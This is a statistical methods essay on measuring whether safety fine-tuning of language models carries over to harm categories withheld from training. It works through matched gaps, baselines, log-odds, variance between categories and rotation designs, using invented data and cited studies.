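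Memorisation in this sense, however, is the effect of a training example on the model's performance on that same example. Feldman and Zhang use a separate term, influence, for the effect of a training example on a different test example. The matched gap is closer to influence because the test prompts are absent from both training sets, though it measures the effect of a whole category of training prompts rather than a single example. The 22-point gap for self-harm in the invented data would show that training on some self-harm requests helps the model refuse others, which is a narrow form of generalisation. To find out whether the model had memorised the self-harm prompts it was trained on, a researcher would have to test it on those prompts too.

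### The model before safety fine-tuning

Neither gap shows how much refusal of the withheld category the fine-tuning produced. A researcher can measure that by giving the same test prompts to the model before safety fine-tuning. The rise in refusal from that starting point to the model trained without c is the gain from training on other categories. Dividing it by the gain from training on everything gives the share that transferred:

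*share transferred = (withheld rate − starting rate) ÷ (trained rate − starting rate)*

The invented table leaves out the starting model's refusal rates, which are needed to work out how much of the gain transferred. In the table, the model refused 90% of self-harm requests when that category was included in training and 68% when it was withheld, a matched gap of 22 points whatever the starting rate. Suppose the starting model refused 10% of these requests. Training on the other four categories then added 58 of the 80 points gained when self-harm was included, so almost three quarters of the gain transferred. If the starting model refused 65%, the other categories added 3 of 25 points, or about an eighth.

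The experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues look strong by this measure. For misinformation requests, training on illegal activities alone produced 78% to 93% of the improvement from broad training, depending on the constitution. For chemical and biological requests, training on harassment alone produced 60% to 78%.

The starting model has to refuse much less often than the fully trained one. Otherwise, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and a few prompts can change the result greatly. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by using models stripped of their refusals, which gave harmful replies to between 73% and 94% of the prompts in three benchmarks. The original releases of these models gave very few. However, stripping out refusals may not remove what a model learned about harm during its earlier safety training, so a high share transferred could partly be old behaviour returning.

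A stricter baseline is a copy of the starting model fine-tuned only on the harmless part of the training data. Any further training can change how often a model refuses, so comparing against this copy would help isolate the effect of the harmful prompts.

### A smaller training set

Withholding a category also shrinks the training set. If the training prompts in the invented data set are split among categories in the same proportions as the test prompts, withholding cybercrime removes 44% of the training prompts, while withholding self-harm removes 11%. Some or all of the 8-point gap for cybercrime might then appear after removing any 44% of the training prompts.

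Feldman and Zhang faced this problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they removed the roughly 32% of training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. Without that control, the whole 3.4-point drop would have seemed to come from losing memorised images.

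In safety training, the effect of a smaller data set seems to depend heavily on the model. Kumar and colleagues reduced their training data by random sampling within three bands of difficulty, using a method that introduces harder examples gradually. The rates of harmful replies on SORRY-Bench were:

| Model | All the data | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 21.1% | 45.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18.7% | 16.4% | 19.8% |

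Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 8.9% may have been luck. In the main experiment, which used the same method with a slightly smaller training set, Qwen averaged 18.4% over three runs. The evidence that losing a quarter of the data harmed Qwen is therefore weak, but the 45.8% after a random cut of half the data is too far from either figure to dismiss so easily. If a random cut can do that much damage, a gap of 8 points after withholding 44% of the data is weak evidence about cybercrime in particular. This concern would hardly apply to LLaMA.

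One remedy is to replace the lost prompts with new ones from the remaining categories. The replacements should be harmful prompts, because harmless ones would reduce the proportion of refusals in the training data and might make the model less likely to refuse anything. Del Pinal and colleagues kept the numbers of safety and helpfulness examples the same in every training set. However, replacement gives the remaining categories more coverage than they had in the full model's training data, and a researcher may not have enough spare prompts.

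The alternative is to shrink the comparison model's training set by removing as many prompts as the withheld category contains, chosen at random from all categories. The matched gap is then the difference between two models trained on the same number of prompts, only one of which saw the withheld category. If the categories differ in size, each size needs its own comparison model. The invented data set would need three, with 200, 100 and 50 prompts removed, if its training counts matched its test counts. If all categories are the same size, one comparison model is enough. With five equal categories, it would train on a random 80% of each, which is as much data as four complete categories.

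The number of training steps needs the same care. Trainers often fix the number of passes through the data, so a smaller set also means fewer updates to the model's weights.

### Rates near 100%

A gap in percentage points also depends on how close the refusal rates are to 100%. Near that ceiling, a large change in a model's inclination to refuse may move the rate only slightly. Statisticians often use log-odds to allow for this. The odds of refusal are the refusal rate divided by the non-refusal rate, so a rate of 80% gives odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A drop of 1 in log-odds lowers a refusal rate of 80% to about 60%, but a rate of 98% only to about 95%.

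In the invented data, weapons and self-harm compare as follows:

| Category | Rates, trained and withheld | Gap in points | Log-odds, trained and withheld | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 98%, 96% | 2 | 3.89, 3.18 | 0.71 |
| Self-harm | 90%, 68% | 22 | 2.20, 0.75 | 1.44 |

The self-harm gap is eleven times as large as the weapons gap in percentage points but only about twice as large in log-odds. Withholding weapons doubled the rate of failures to refuse, from 2% to 4%. The weapons gap is about twice the harassment gap in log-odds (0.34), even though the harassment gap is 6 points and the weapons gap is only 2.

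Log-odds have a serious drawback with small test sets. Of the 50 weapons prompts in the invented data set, the fully trained model refused 49 and the other model refused 48, a difference of one prompt. If the fully trained model had refused all 50, its log-odds would have been infinite.

In real data, too, the category with the larger gap can depend on whether the gap is measured in points or log-odds. With the deontological constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues found that harmful answers to harassment requests rose from 1.0% after broad training to 8.6% after training on illegal activities alone, while harmful answers to cybercrime requests rose from 11.9% to 29.6% after training on harassment alone. Cybercrime has the larger gap in points (17.7 against 7.6), but harassment has the larger gap in log-odds (about 2.3 against 1.1). The harassment test had only 21 prompts, with five replies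 to each, so 1.0% is one harmful reply in 105. Two more harmful replies after broad training would have cut the harassment gap in log-odds to about 1.2. The experimenters had not screened either pair of categories for overlapping prompts, which adds to the uncertainty.

Percentage points are the better measure of how many more harmful answers users would receive. Log-odds are more useful for comparing how much withholding weakened refusal in different categories, provided that each rate is based on enough failures to refuse. Reporting both rates along with the gap lets readers calculate either measure.

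### What the matched gap costs

The matched gap requires one extra model, trained on every category. Testing a single withheld category therefore takes two training runs instead of one, and rotating through five categories takes six instead of five. All the gaps in a rotation share that extra model, so an unlucky training run for it can shift them together. By comparison, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 to 4,000 models for each of their data sets to estimate memorisation of individual examples.

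The test prompts must also stay out of the extra model's training data. A researcher who never trains any model on self-harm prompts can use all of them for testing. A matched comparison requires training on some of them, which leaves fewer for the test. In the cell-image experiment in *WILDS*, the matched comparison halved the test set.

Keeping exact copies of training requests out of the test is not enough. Feldman and Zhang found that the training images with the greatest influence on a test image were nearly all near-duplicates of it or from the same set of photographs. Similarly, if one wording of a harmful request is in the training data and another is in the test, the matched gap will be too large. A researcher can avoid this by grouping the rewordings of each request and putting each group entirely in training or entirely in the test.

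## Why is one withheld category rarely enough?

A test on one withheld category measures only one gap in refusal, so it can't show how much the gap varies between categories. An interval computed from the prompts therefore applies only to that category, while the usual question is how well refusal carries over to unseen harms in general.

### Splitting the variance

The invented data set from the previous section shows how much such an interval can leave out. Its five matched gaps are 8, 2, 6, 2 and 22 points, which average 8. The squared differences from the average sum to 272, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 68 squared points.

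Part of that variance is prompt noise. A refusal rate of *p* per cent measured on *n* prompts has a variance of *p*(100 − *p*) ÷ *n*, and the variances of the two rates in a gap add. For the invented data, the sums are:

| Category | Trained rate and withheld rate | Prompt-noise variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | (92 × 8 + 84 × 16) ÷ 200 | 10.4 |
| Fraud | (95 × 5 + 93 × 7) ÷ 100 | 11.3 |
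| Harassment | (80 × 20 + 74 × 26) ÷ 50 | 70.5 |
| Weapons | (98 × 2 + 96 × 4) ÷ 50 | 11.6 |
| Self-harm | (90 × 10 + 68 × 32) ÷ 50 | 61.5 |

These average about 33. Subtracting 33 from 68 leaves 35 for real differences between categories, and its square root gives a spread of 5.9 points.

The split is rough. The formula treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts, but they answered the same ones. When one model refuses a prompt, the other usually does too, so the true prompt noise is probably below 33 and the remainder above 35. But the remainder also includes training-run noise, since each model was trained only once. There are also only five gaps. Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether results differ by more than their measurement error, gives a p-value of about 0.13 here, so prompt noise alone could conceivably have produced the whole pattern.

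With ten times as many prompts in every category, the 33 would fall to about 3. The 35 would stay where it is.

### What each fold would have suggested

Suppose the researcher had run only the self-harm fold. The gap is 22 points and its prompt-noise variance is 61.5, so the standard error is 7.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 37. The paper would report a large and statistically significant loss of refusal, nearly three times the average across the five categories. The same calculation for every fold, still with the invented numbers, gives:

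| Category withheld | Matched gap | 95% interval from prompts | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 8 | 2 to 14 | Withholding does moderate damage |
| Fraud | 2 | −5 to 9 | Refusal is general |
| Harassment | 6 | −10 to 22 | The test was too small to tell |
| Weapons | 2 | −5 to 9 | Refusal is general |
| Self-harm | 22 | 7 to 37 | The model mostly learned the kinds of request it saw |

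Five researchers who used the same model and training data but withheld different categories could thus publish four different conclusions. The one who withheld cybercrime would get a result exactly equal to the average, but would have no way to know that.

All five intervals contain the average of 8 because the test sets are small, though the self-harm interval barely includes it. If every category had ten times as many prompts and the refusal rates stayed the same, the self-harm interval would run from 17 to 27 and the fraud and weapons intervals from about 0 to 4, so three of the five would miss the average. Adding prompts therefore improves the estimate for the withheld category but makes the interval more misleading as an estimate for harms in general.

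The between-category variance of 35 comes from comparing five folds, so a researcher with only one fold could not estimate it. If the researcher did know it, adding it to the 61.5 for self-harm would give a standard error of 9.8 points and an interval from about 3 to 41. For fraud, the interval would be −11 to 15. Even with unlimited prompts, testing one category could estimate the average only to within about 12 points either way.

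### What statisticians make of a single unit

Medical researchers call the equivalent design "one cluster per condition" and don't accept it as a valid trial. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticised a study of a therapy for older adults with depression. One hospital offered the therapy plus usual care and another offered usual care alone, with 41 participants at each. If patients at the first hospital did better, the therapy might have helped them, or that hospital's patients might have done better without it. The design has zero degrees of freedom for telling these explanations apart, and recruiting more patients at the same two hospitals would not add any.

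A raw gap from one withheld category has the same fault, with categories corresponding to hospitals and prompts to patients. The matched gap removes the effect of the category's own difficulty, but withholding may still reduce performance on this category more than on most others.

Even one observation has a little value, because it can give a finite confidence interval. Rodríguez shows this in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* and describes the contrary belief as statistical folklore. Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, derives such an interval for a value drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are both unknown. The researcher must fix a reference value in advance. If that value is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −9.15 to 10.15 times the observation.

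For the self-harm gap of 22 points, the interval runs from −201 to 223. Since a gap can't lie outside −100 to 100, this rules out nothing. The fraud gap of 2 points would give −18 to 20, which rules out some values but is still compatible with withholding being harmless or very damaging. The method also assumes that the researcher chose the category at random, which few researchers do.

### A study with two category pairs

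The paper by Del Pinal and colleagues is a good test of how much a few categories can support, because it makes one very large claim about size and several finer claims about order. These claims rest mainly on two pairs of categories: models trained on harassment and tested on chemical and biological requests, and models trained on illegal activities and tested on misinformation.

Their headline figure is that even the worst of these narrow models gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the model it started from. That figure covers all 240 HarmBench prompts they used, including those in the category the model was trained on. On the withheld categories alone, the smallest fall was 53 points, from 97.6% to 44.3%.

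The test sets for the withheld categories are small. The results table lists 42 chemical and biological prompts and 54 misinformation prompts, with five sampled replies to each, although elsewhere the appendices mention 100 prompts for each withheld category. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the results for each of the twelve training recipes come from a single fine-tuned model.

These problems don't overturn the finding of a large fall in harmful responses, but a confidence interval calculated from two categories can't support it. Averaged over the four constitutions, harmful responses fell by 58 points on one withheld category and by 70 on the other. Two results leave one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 and the interval for the average fall runs from −12 to 140 points. Because that interval includes zero, the two results, taken literally, don't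 show that the training helped.

That interval leaves out the paper's other results. The experimenters also tested the same narrow models on the remaining HarmBench categories, which gives ten one-way pairs of a trained and an untrained category, or 40 results over the four constitutions. The smallest of the 40 falls is 39 points. For the harassment-trained models, the average fall ranged from 57 to 86 points over five untrained categories, with a standard deviation of about 13. A new category would show no improvement only if its fall were more than five standard deviations below the average. The experimenters screened only two of the ten pairs for overlapping prompts, so overlap may have inflated some of the other falls, but it seems unlikely to have produced all of them.

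Other evidence doesn't depend on harm categories. Del Pinal and colleagues asked each model whether it would endorse various ethical statements. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model took the utilitarian side on 84% of the relevant items, against 61% for the starting model and 35% for the deontological one, so the training had changed something broader than a rule about harassment.

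The rankings are another matter. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the constitution that looks safest after broad training may not be the one that carries over best to new harms. With broad training, three of the four did about equally well on misinformation and the subordinate one did worst. When misinformation was the withheld category, the consequentialist model fell clearly behind the virtuous and deontological ones. But on chemical and biological requests the order was different again:

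| Constitution | Chemical and biological, after harassment training | Misinformation, after harassment training | Misinformation, after illegal-activities training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 31.9% | 18.9% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 36.7% | 26.7% | 15.2% |
| Virtuous | 44.3% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 44.3% | 51.9% | 28.9% |

The first and last columns are the two pairs that the paper screened and chose as tests. The middle column shows the result of a different choice. The virtuous model trained on harassment is joint worst on chemical and biological requests but easily the best on misinformation. Someone who had tested harassment training on misinformation would have recommended a different constitution. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) uses the term "benchmark lottery" for this problem, in which modest changes to a set of tasks produce different winners.

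The significance tests don't settle the question, partly because they count the five replies to a prompt as independent, although replies to the same prompt tend to agree. For the 9-point difference on misinformation between the consequentialist and deontological models, the p-value is about 0.01 if all 270 replies per model are independent. If the five replies to each prompt always agreed, there would in effect be 54 per model, and the p-value would be about 0.23. The correct value is between these two, and a test that matched the models prompt by prompt might do better than either calculation. The paper's confidence intervals avoid the mistake by resampling prompts. Neither method tests whether the difference holds in other categories.

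Judging which of two constitutions is better depends on the number of category pairs, and two pairs are too few whatever the prompts show. If the constitutions were equally good and each had an even chance of winning any pair, one of them would win both pairs half the time. One would win all of five pairs one time in 16, and all of six pairs one time in 32. *Randomised and non-randomised studies to estimate the effect of community-level public health interventions* gives a similar threshold for medical trials that match clusters in pairs, where a comparison with fewer than five or six pairs cannot produce a p-value under 0.05.

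The subordinate constitution's last place looks more reliable than the rest of the order, because it comes last or joint last on all ten pairs. Those ten results come from only two trained models, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments, but nothing in the data contradicts that placement.

The paper's main claim about rankings is that they *can* change, and a single real reversal is enough to show that. But determining which constitution carries over best requires evidence about categories in general. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that they explored only "a couple" of categories and call for tests across many combinations.

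### Choosing the category after seeing the results

So far we have assumed that the withheld category is chosen at random. If the researcher instead chooses it after looking at the gaps, the reported figure is biased as well as uncertain.

In the invented data, the average gap is 8 points, but someone who ran all five folds and published only the best would report 2, and someone who published only the worst would report 22. The smallest of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The invented gaps have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so with normally distributed gaps, picking the smallest would lower the reported gap by almost 10 points on average, more than the average gap itself. Even if the true gap were exactly 8 points for every category, prompt noise of the size estimated above would bring the smallest of five measured gaps down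 to about 1 point on average.

A gap selected for being extreme will also tend to shrink on a second test, because it was extreme partly by luck. On the variance estimates above, only about 36% of the distance between the self-harm gap and the average reflects something real about self-harm. The best guess for the gap on new self-harm prompts is therefore about 13 points, not 22.

This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher may drop a category because the judge seems to score it incorrectly or because the fully trained model does badly on it, and researchers tend to notice both problems after seeing the results. Del Pinal and colleagues left copyright out of their general safety score for the second reason. Their choice of test pairs was less open to this bias because they picked pairs of categories that are far apart in meaning, a criterion that doesn't depend on the scores and should,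 if anything, make transfer harder.

The simplest protection is to name the category and the reason for choosing it before training starts. Drawing the category at random also works, and then nobody needs to trust the reason. Either step removes the bias but does not reduce the spread between categories. A researcher who has already run several folds should report all of them.

### Single splits in language processing

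Language-processing researchers had a similar argument some years ago about shared test sets. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) studied part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For years, researchers had compared taggers on one fixed division of *Wall Street Journal* text. Gorman and Bedrick ran six published taggers on that division and reproduced the accepted ranking, with a statistically significant difference between each tagger and the next. They then repeated the comparison on twenty random divisions of the same text.

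Most of the ranking held up. The exception was the Stanford tagger's narrow win over a tagger called LAPOS, by 97.35% to 97.22% on a test of about 130,000 words. On twenty random divisions, its lead was significant in only one, and it lost in two. On a version of the text with more careful labels, it lost in fourteen of twenty. Gorman and Bedrick applied a stricter significance threshold to the random divisions, which partly explains why its lead was so rarely significant, but not why it sometimes lost. They suspected that years of tuning to one test set had rewarded systems that happened to suit it, and that publication had made this worse, since papers without an improvement on the standard test rarely appeared. Publication could skew the results of held-out category tests in the same way if striking gaps are easier to publish.

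*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of dividing the data on seven tasks, then tested the same systems on newly sampled text of the kind they were supposed to handle. Random divisions overestimated performance on the new text in every task. In one task, a program had to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random divisions, but only 45% fewer on new text. Deliberately difficult divisions, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, generally gave closer estimates, but these were still too high in most tasks. Random divisions also ranked two versions of a part-of-speech tagger in the wrong order. Removing one component lowered the tagger's score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random divisions but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text.

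Søgaard and colleagues recommended using several independent test sets or, failing that, several divisions biased in different ways. Withholding a harm category is one such biased division, so the advice amounts to withholding more than one category. Gorman and Bedrick's remedy would help less here, because reshuffling prompts twenty times shows how much the result depends on the prompts but leaves the categories the same. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, extended that approach to 200 measurements per tagger on each data set. They conceded, as Søgaard and colleagues point out, that the estimates hold only if the data sets represent some wider population.

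*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) attributes the continuing lack of consensus largely to earlier studies having tested too few languages, data sets and splits.

### When one category is enough

Withholding one category is enough when the claim is only about that category. For example, a developer with no self-harm prompts to train on may want to know how the model will handle such requests. The spread between categories is irrelevant to that developer. In the invented data, leaving self-harm out leads to a 22-point drop, with an interval from 7 to 37. Testing more self-harm prompts and repeating the training would make this estimate more precise.

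One well-measured failure on a single withheld category is also enough to refute the claim that safety fine-tuning carries over to every kind of harm. A success on that category can't prove the claim, because there may still be failures on others.

The remaining defence of using one category is that the effect is too large for any plausible spread between categories to explain, as with the fall in harmful responses that Del Pinal and colleagues found. That defence requires an estimate of the spread, which has to come from other studies when only one category is withheld. The six gaps reported in Fomin's experiments with malicious-prompt classifiers give a rough estimate, a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that spread, a single gap could easily lie 20 points from the average, even before counting prompt noise. Refusal training may behave differently, but if its spread is similar,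 a single gap of 5 or 15 points is weak evidence about the average.

The defence supports the claim that training on one category made other harms much rarer, but not an estimate of how much safety the model lost by not being trained on the other categories. Averaged over the four constitutions, Del Pinal and colleagues' matched gap was about 29 points for chemical and biological requests and 11 for misinformation. These gaps differ by almost as much as their average, and the experiment can't show which of them another category's gap would be closer to.

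## What does rotating the withheld category add, and what does it leave out?

If one withheld category is weak evidence about the others, researchers can withhold each category in turn. Image recognition researchers have long done this with "domains", or kinds of picture. For example, they might train a model on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, standardised the practice with DomainBed, a software package that withholds each domain of seven image data sets in turn.

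Most of that procedure carries over to harm categories:

1. Fix the list of categories before training anything. Give each prompt every label that applies, and drop prompts with more than one label from the whole data set. Dropping them once, rather than separately for each fold, keeps the folds alike except for the missing category.
2. Set aside test prompts in every category.
3. For each fold, choose the training settings, including the point at which training stops, without using any prompt from the withheld category.
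4. Train one model per withheld category with the same recipe, and one comparison model on all the categories.
5. Score every model on every category's test prompts with the same judge. The extra scoring is cheap and shows whether withholding fraud, for example, also weakens refusal of cybercrime.
6. Report both refusal rates and the number of prompts for every fold, as well as the average gap.

### How tuning on the withheld category leaks

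The third step is the easiest to get wrong. A developer can't decide when to stop training by using prompts for a harm that nobody has thought of, but a researcher running the test has the withheld prompts and could use them this way. If the researcher saves the model at several points and keeps the version that refuses the most withheld prompts, those prompts have helped to select the model. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that data used for early stopping or tuning remain development data.

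Nested rotation avoids this by running a second rotation inside each fold. In the self-harm fold of the invented data set, the researcher would withhold each of the other four categories in turn, train on the remaining three, and pick the setting with the best average refusal on those four. The following figures are also invented:

| Passes through the training data | Average refusal in the inner rotation | Refusal of self-harm prompts |
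|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% |
| 3 | 81% | 70% |

Nested rotation selects two passes. The fold then has a refusal rate of 68%, which is 22 points below the comparison model's 90%. A researcher who looked at the last column would select one pass and report a gap of 14 points.

Some of those 8 points may be luck, since they amount to four prompts out of 50. If all three settings truly gave 68%, the best of three independent scores would still average about 74%. The bias would be smaller here because the three models answer the same prompts. The rest of the difference may be real, if a single pass works better for self-harm. But the score would then apply to a developer who has self-harm prompts to tune on, which is not the situation the test imitates. Tuning this way in every fold biases all the gaps downwards, so averaging them doesn't remove the bias.

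Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, gives a simple example of the luck involved. The values to predict scatter around zero. One model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. The other predicts the average of its training data, which is always slightly wrong. With four fifths of the data in training and one fifth in the test, Lei's formula implies that the worse model scores better on the test about 42% of the time, however large the data set. Lei adds that rotating the test data doesn't solve this problem. An inner rotation can therefore also select a poor setting by luck, but that luck doesn't inflate the score on the withheld category.

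Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings on real data. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 68.9% over the seven data sets when they chose settings on the withheld domain, 67.0% when they used unseen images from the training domains, and 63.8% with nested rotation. They don't accept the first way as valid benchmarking, even though they limited it to 20 settings and allowed no early stopping. Using it also changed how the training methods ranked. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for patterns that hold in every training domain, scored 1.0 point below ordinary training when settings were chosen the second way, but 0.3 points above it when they were chosen the first way.

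Nested rotation did worst mainly because of one data set, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between images and labels varies by domain. Without it, nested rotation trails the second method by only 0.8 points. Using unseen prompts from the trained categories is therefore a reasonable alternative that requires fewer resources, although it may favour settings that suit familiar harms. Researchers who fix every setting in advance need neither method.

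### What rotation adds

In the invented data, rotation gives an average gap of 8 points, regardless of which category the researcher would have picked. It also shows how much the gap varies between categories, which a single fold can't, and that self-harm has the largest gap. The average still depends on which categories are included, and would be 4.5 points without self-harm.

VLCS, one of the data sets in DomainBed, shows the same benefit with real figures. It combines four collections of photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with the best published result:

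| Withheld collection | Best published result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| C | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| L | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| S | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| V | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| Average | 75.9% | 77.4% |

Someone who withheld only collection L would have ranked the two methods the other way round.

Even after rotation, the average result could change substantially with a different set of collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and the average accuracy of 77.4% had a standard error of 0.3 points. That estimates how much the average would change if someone repeated the experiment on the same four collections. If we treat the four collections as a sample of possible collections, the standard error is about 7.3 points, which is a rough guide to how much the average would change with four others. Part of the difference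 between collections is due to difficulty, because these are plain accuracies rather than matched gaps.

### Why the folds are not independent

With *k* categories, each fold trains on *k* − 1 of them, and any two folds share *k* − 2. In a five-category rotation, any two models therefore share three of their four training categories. A batch of badly written refusals in the cybercrime data would affect four of the five folds.

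The matched gaps also all use the same comparison model. Suppose an unlucky training run leaves that model refusing 3 points less often in every category of the invented data. The gaps would then be 5, −1, 3, −1 and 19 instead of 8, 2, 6, 2 and 22. The average would fall from 8 to 5, but the standard deviation would still be 8.2, so you couldn't detect the error from the five results.

Let σ² be the variance of each gap over repetitions of the whole experiment, and let γ be the covariance of any two gaps, meaning how far they tend to move together. Then:

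*variance of the average gap = σ² ÷ k + (k − 1) × γ ÷ k*

The usual estimate is the squared standard deviation of the gaps divided by *k*. On average, it equals (σ² − γ) ÷ *k*, which is too small by exactly γ. Adding categories doesn't reduce that shortfall.

For the invented data, the usual variance estimate is 68 ÷ 5 = 13.6, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. If training-run noise in the comparison model typically moves all the gaps together by 3 points, γ is at least 9, and the standard error rises to about 4.8. With 15 categories and the same spread, the usual formula would give 2.1 points instead of the correct 3.7. Only error shared by all categories makes the usual formula too low in this way, and training the comparison model repeatedly would reduce that error.

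### Why no formula fully repairs the variance

Estimating γ from the same rotation and adding it back would not give the right variance in general. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can give the right variance on average for every distribution of data. K-fold cross-validation is the general name for splitting data into *k* parts and testing on each part after training on the others.

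The core of the proof is short if each category counts as one observation. Let μ be the true average gap. The square of a gap has an expected value of σ² + μ², and the product of two different gaps has an expected value of γ + μ². A formula that adds *a* times the average square to *b* times the average product therefore has this expected value:

*aσ² + bγ + (a + b)μ²*

Matching the variance of the average gap requires *a* = 1 ÷ *k* and *b* = (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*, which add up to 1. Keeping μ² out of the answer requires *a* and *b* to add up to zero, so no choice does both. The products can't separate a shared error from a change in the true average, which is also why the unlucky comparison model went unnoticed.

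Bengio and Grandvalet's full proof allows for many test examples per fold. This adds a third unknown, the covariance between examples scored by the same model, and gives four equations with three unknowns. They also rule out formulas that use anything other than squares and products. Splitting the same data into new folds doesn't help, because the new results are not independent of the old ones. In their simulations with linear regression, ignoring the covariances could produce an error as large as the variance.

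The theorem still allows formulas that are slightly wrong on average, or correct under extra assumptions. One example is Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which adjusts the variance for the correlation between splits.

### What later theory adds

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) reports a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features in which confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The paper's proposed remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but unlike nested tuning, its purpose is to estimate the variance. It does this by repeating the whole cross-validation on parts of the data, which requires many runs of cross-validation, each with many model fits (*Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, 2026).

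Bates and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many possible data sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model at hand. The same caution seems sensible for rotated refusal tests, which evaluate a training method rather than the released model. A developer would normally release a model trained on every category, and no fold tests that model on an unseen harm. The model in each fold is also trained on one category fewer, so the released model may handle a new harm somewhat better than the rotated average suggests.

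*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) proves that its confidence intervals become exact as the number of observations grows, provided that the training method is sufficiently stable. One version of this condition requires that replacing a single training observation barely changes the model's errors. The intervals describe the *k* models actually trained and treat the random choices made in training as fixed. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) adds that this approach works only if training contributes much less variation than the test data. Its method instead resamples the observations and repeats the cross-validation, with a shortcut that reduces the computing.

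O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance that holds at any sample size. It separates variation in the data from variation due to how the data are split. Ordinary rotation avoids most of the splitting variation that random withholding leaves in, because it tests every observation equally often. This is useful for designing a rotation, but the formula contains unknown quantities that can't be estimated precisely from five categories.

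All of these results assume independent observations:

| Work | What it provides | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Grandvalet | Proof that no universal unbiased variance estimate exists | Training that ignores the order of the observations |
| Bates and colleagues | Wider intervals that did well in simulations | Many extra model fits |
| Bayle and colleagues | Large-sample intervals | Many observations and stable training |
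| Cai and colleagues | Intervals from resampling | Repeated model fits |
| O'Connell and Speiser | Exact variance formula | Random seeds held fixed or averaged over |

A harm-category test provides too few independent observations, whether a researcher counts prompts or categories. The invented data set has 450 test prompts, but prompts in the same category resemble one another. Baygin and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. By that reasoning, the 450 prompts count as only five independent units, one per category, for a claim about new harm categories.

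Counting categories instead leaves only five observations, which nobody drew at random. Replacing one of only four training categories is also a large change, so the stability condition looks doubtful. Bates and colleagues say it is unclear how the large-sample theory applies even to their simulation with 90 observations. The guarantees for the intervals therefore no longer hold, but the impossibility result does, because a formula that fails for independent observations can't be correct for every kind of data.

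### Withholding pairs and related groups

A researcher can also withhold several categories at once. This makes the test harder because it can remove similar categories together, as happened when Fomin withheld both data sets of harmful requests. It also removes more training data, so the researcher must randomly remove more of the comparison model's training data to match.

Withholding pairs also provides more folds, since five categories form ten pairs and ten categories form 45, but these folds contain no new categories. Suppose that withholding a pair in the invented data produces a gap equal to the average of its two members' gaps. The ten results would run from 2 to 15 points, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4.8. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 3.7 from the original five folds. The smaller standard error would be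 misleading because all ten results are averages of the same five numbers.

With real data, the gap from withholding two categories together would not match the simple average of their separate gaps so neatly, and the differences are the useful part. In the invented data, withholding cybercrime produces a gap of 8 points and withholding fraud produces a gap of 2, for an average of 5. If withholding both produced an average gap of 20 points, and removing the same amount of training data at random did not, each category had probably been making up for the absence of the other.

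Researchers who can't run every pair can still test each category equally often. With five categories arranged in a circle, withholding each neighbouring pair in turn takes five folds and tests every category twice. This follows O'Connell and Speiser's advice better than drawing five pairs at random, which may test one category four times and another only once.

Grouping categories can also reduce the number of folds. A researcher with 15 categories might sort them into five families, such as crimes for money or physical violence, and withhold one family at a time. The spread then comes from five results instead of 15, but each fold comes closer to testing a new kind of harm rather than a new variety of a familiar one. Baygin and colleagues say the withheld unit should match whatever will be new when people use the model. Withholding families therefore suits a claim about unfamiliar kinds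 of harm, while withholding single categories suits a claim about gaps in an otherwise complete policy.

### The cost in training runs

The counts in the table are based on one training run per model and include one comparison model trained on every category. In the cases with tuning, the researcher chooses among three settings.

| Design | 5 categories | 10 categories | 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
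| One withheld category, settings fixed in advance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rotation, settings fixed in advance | 6 | 11 | 16 |
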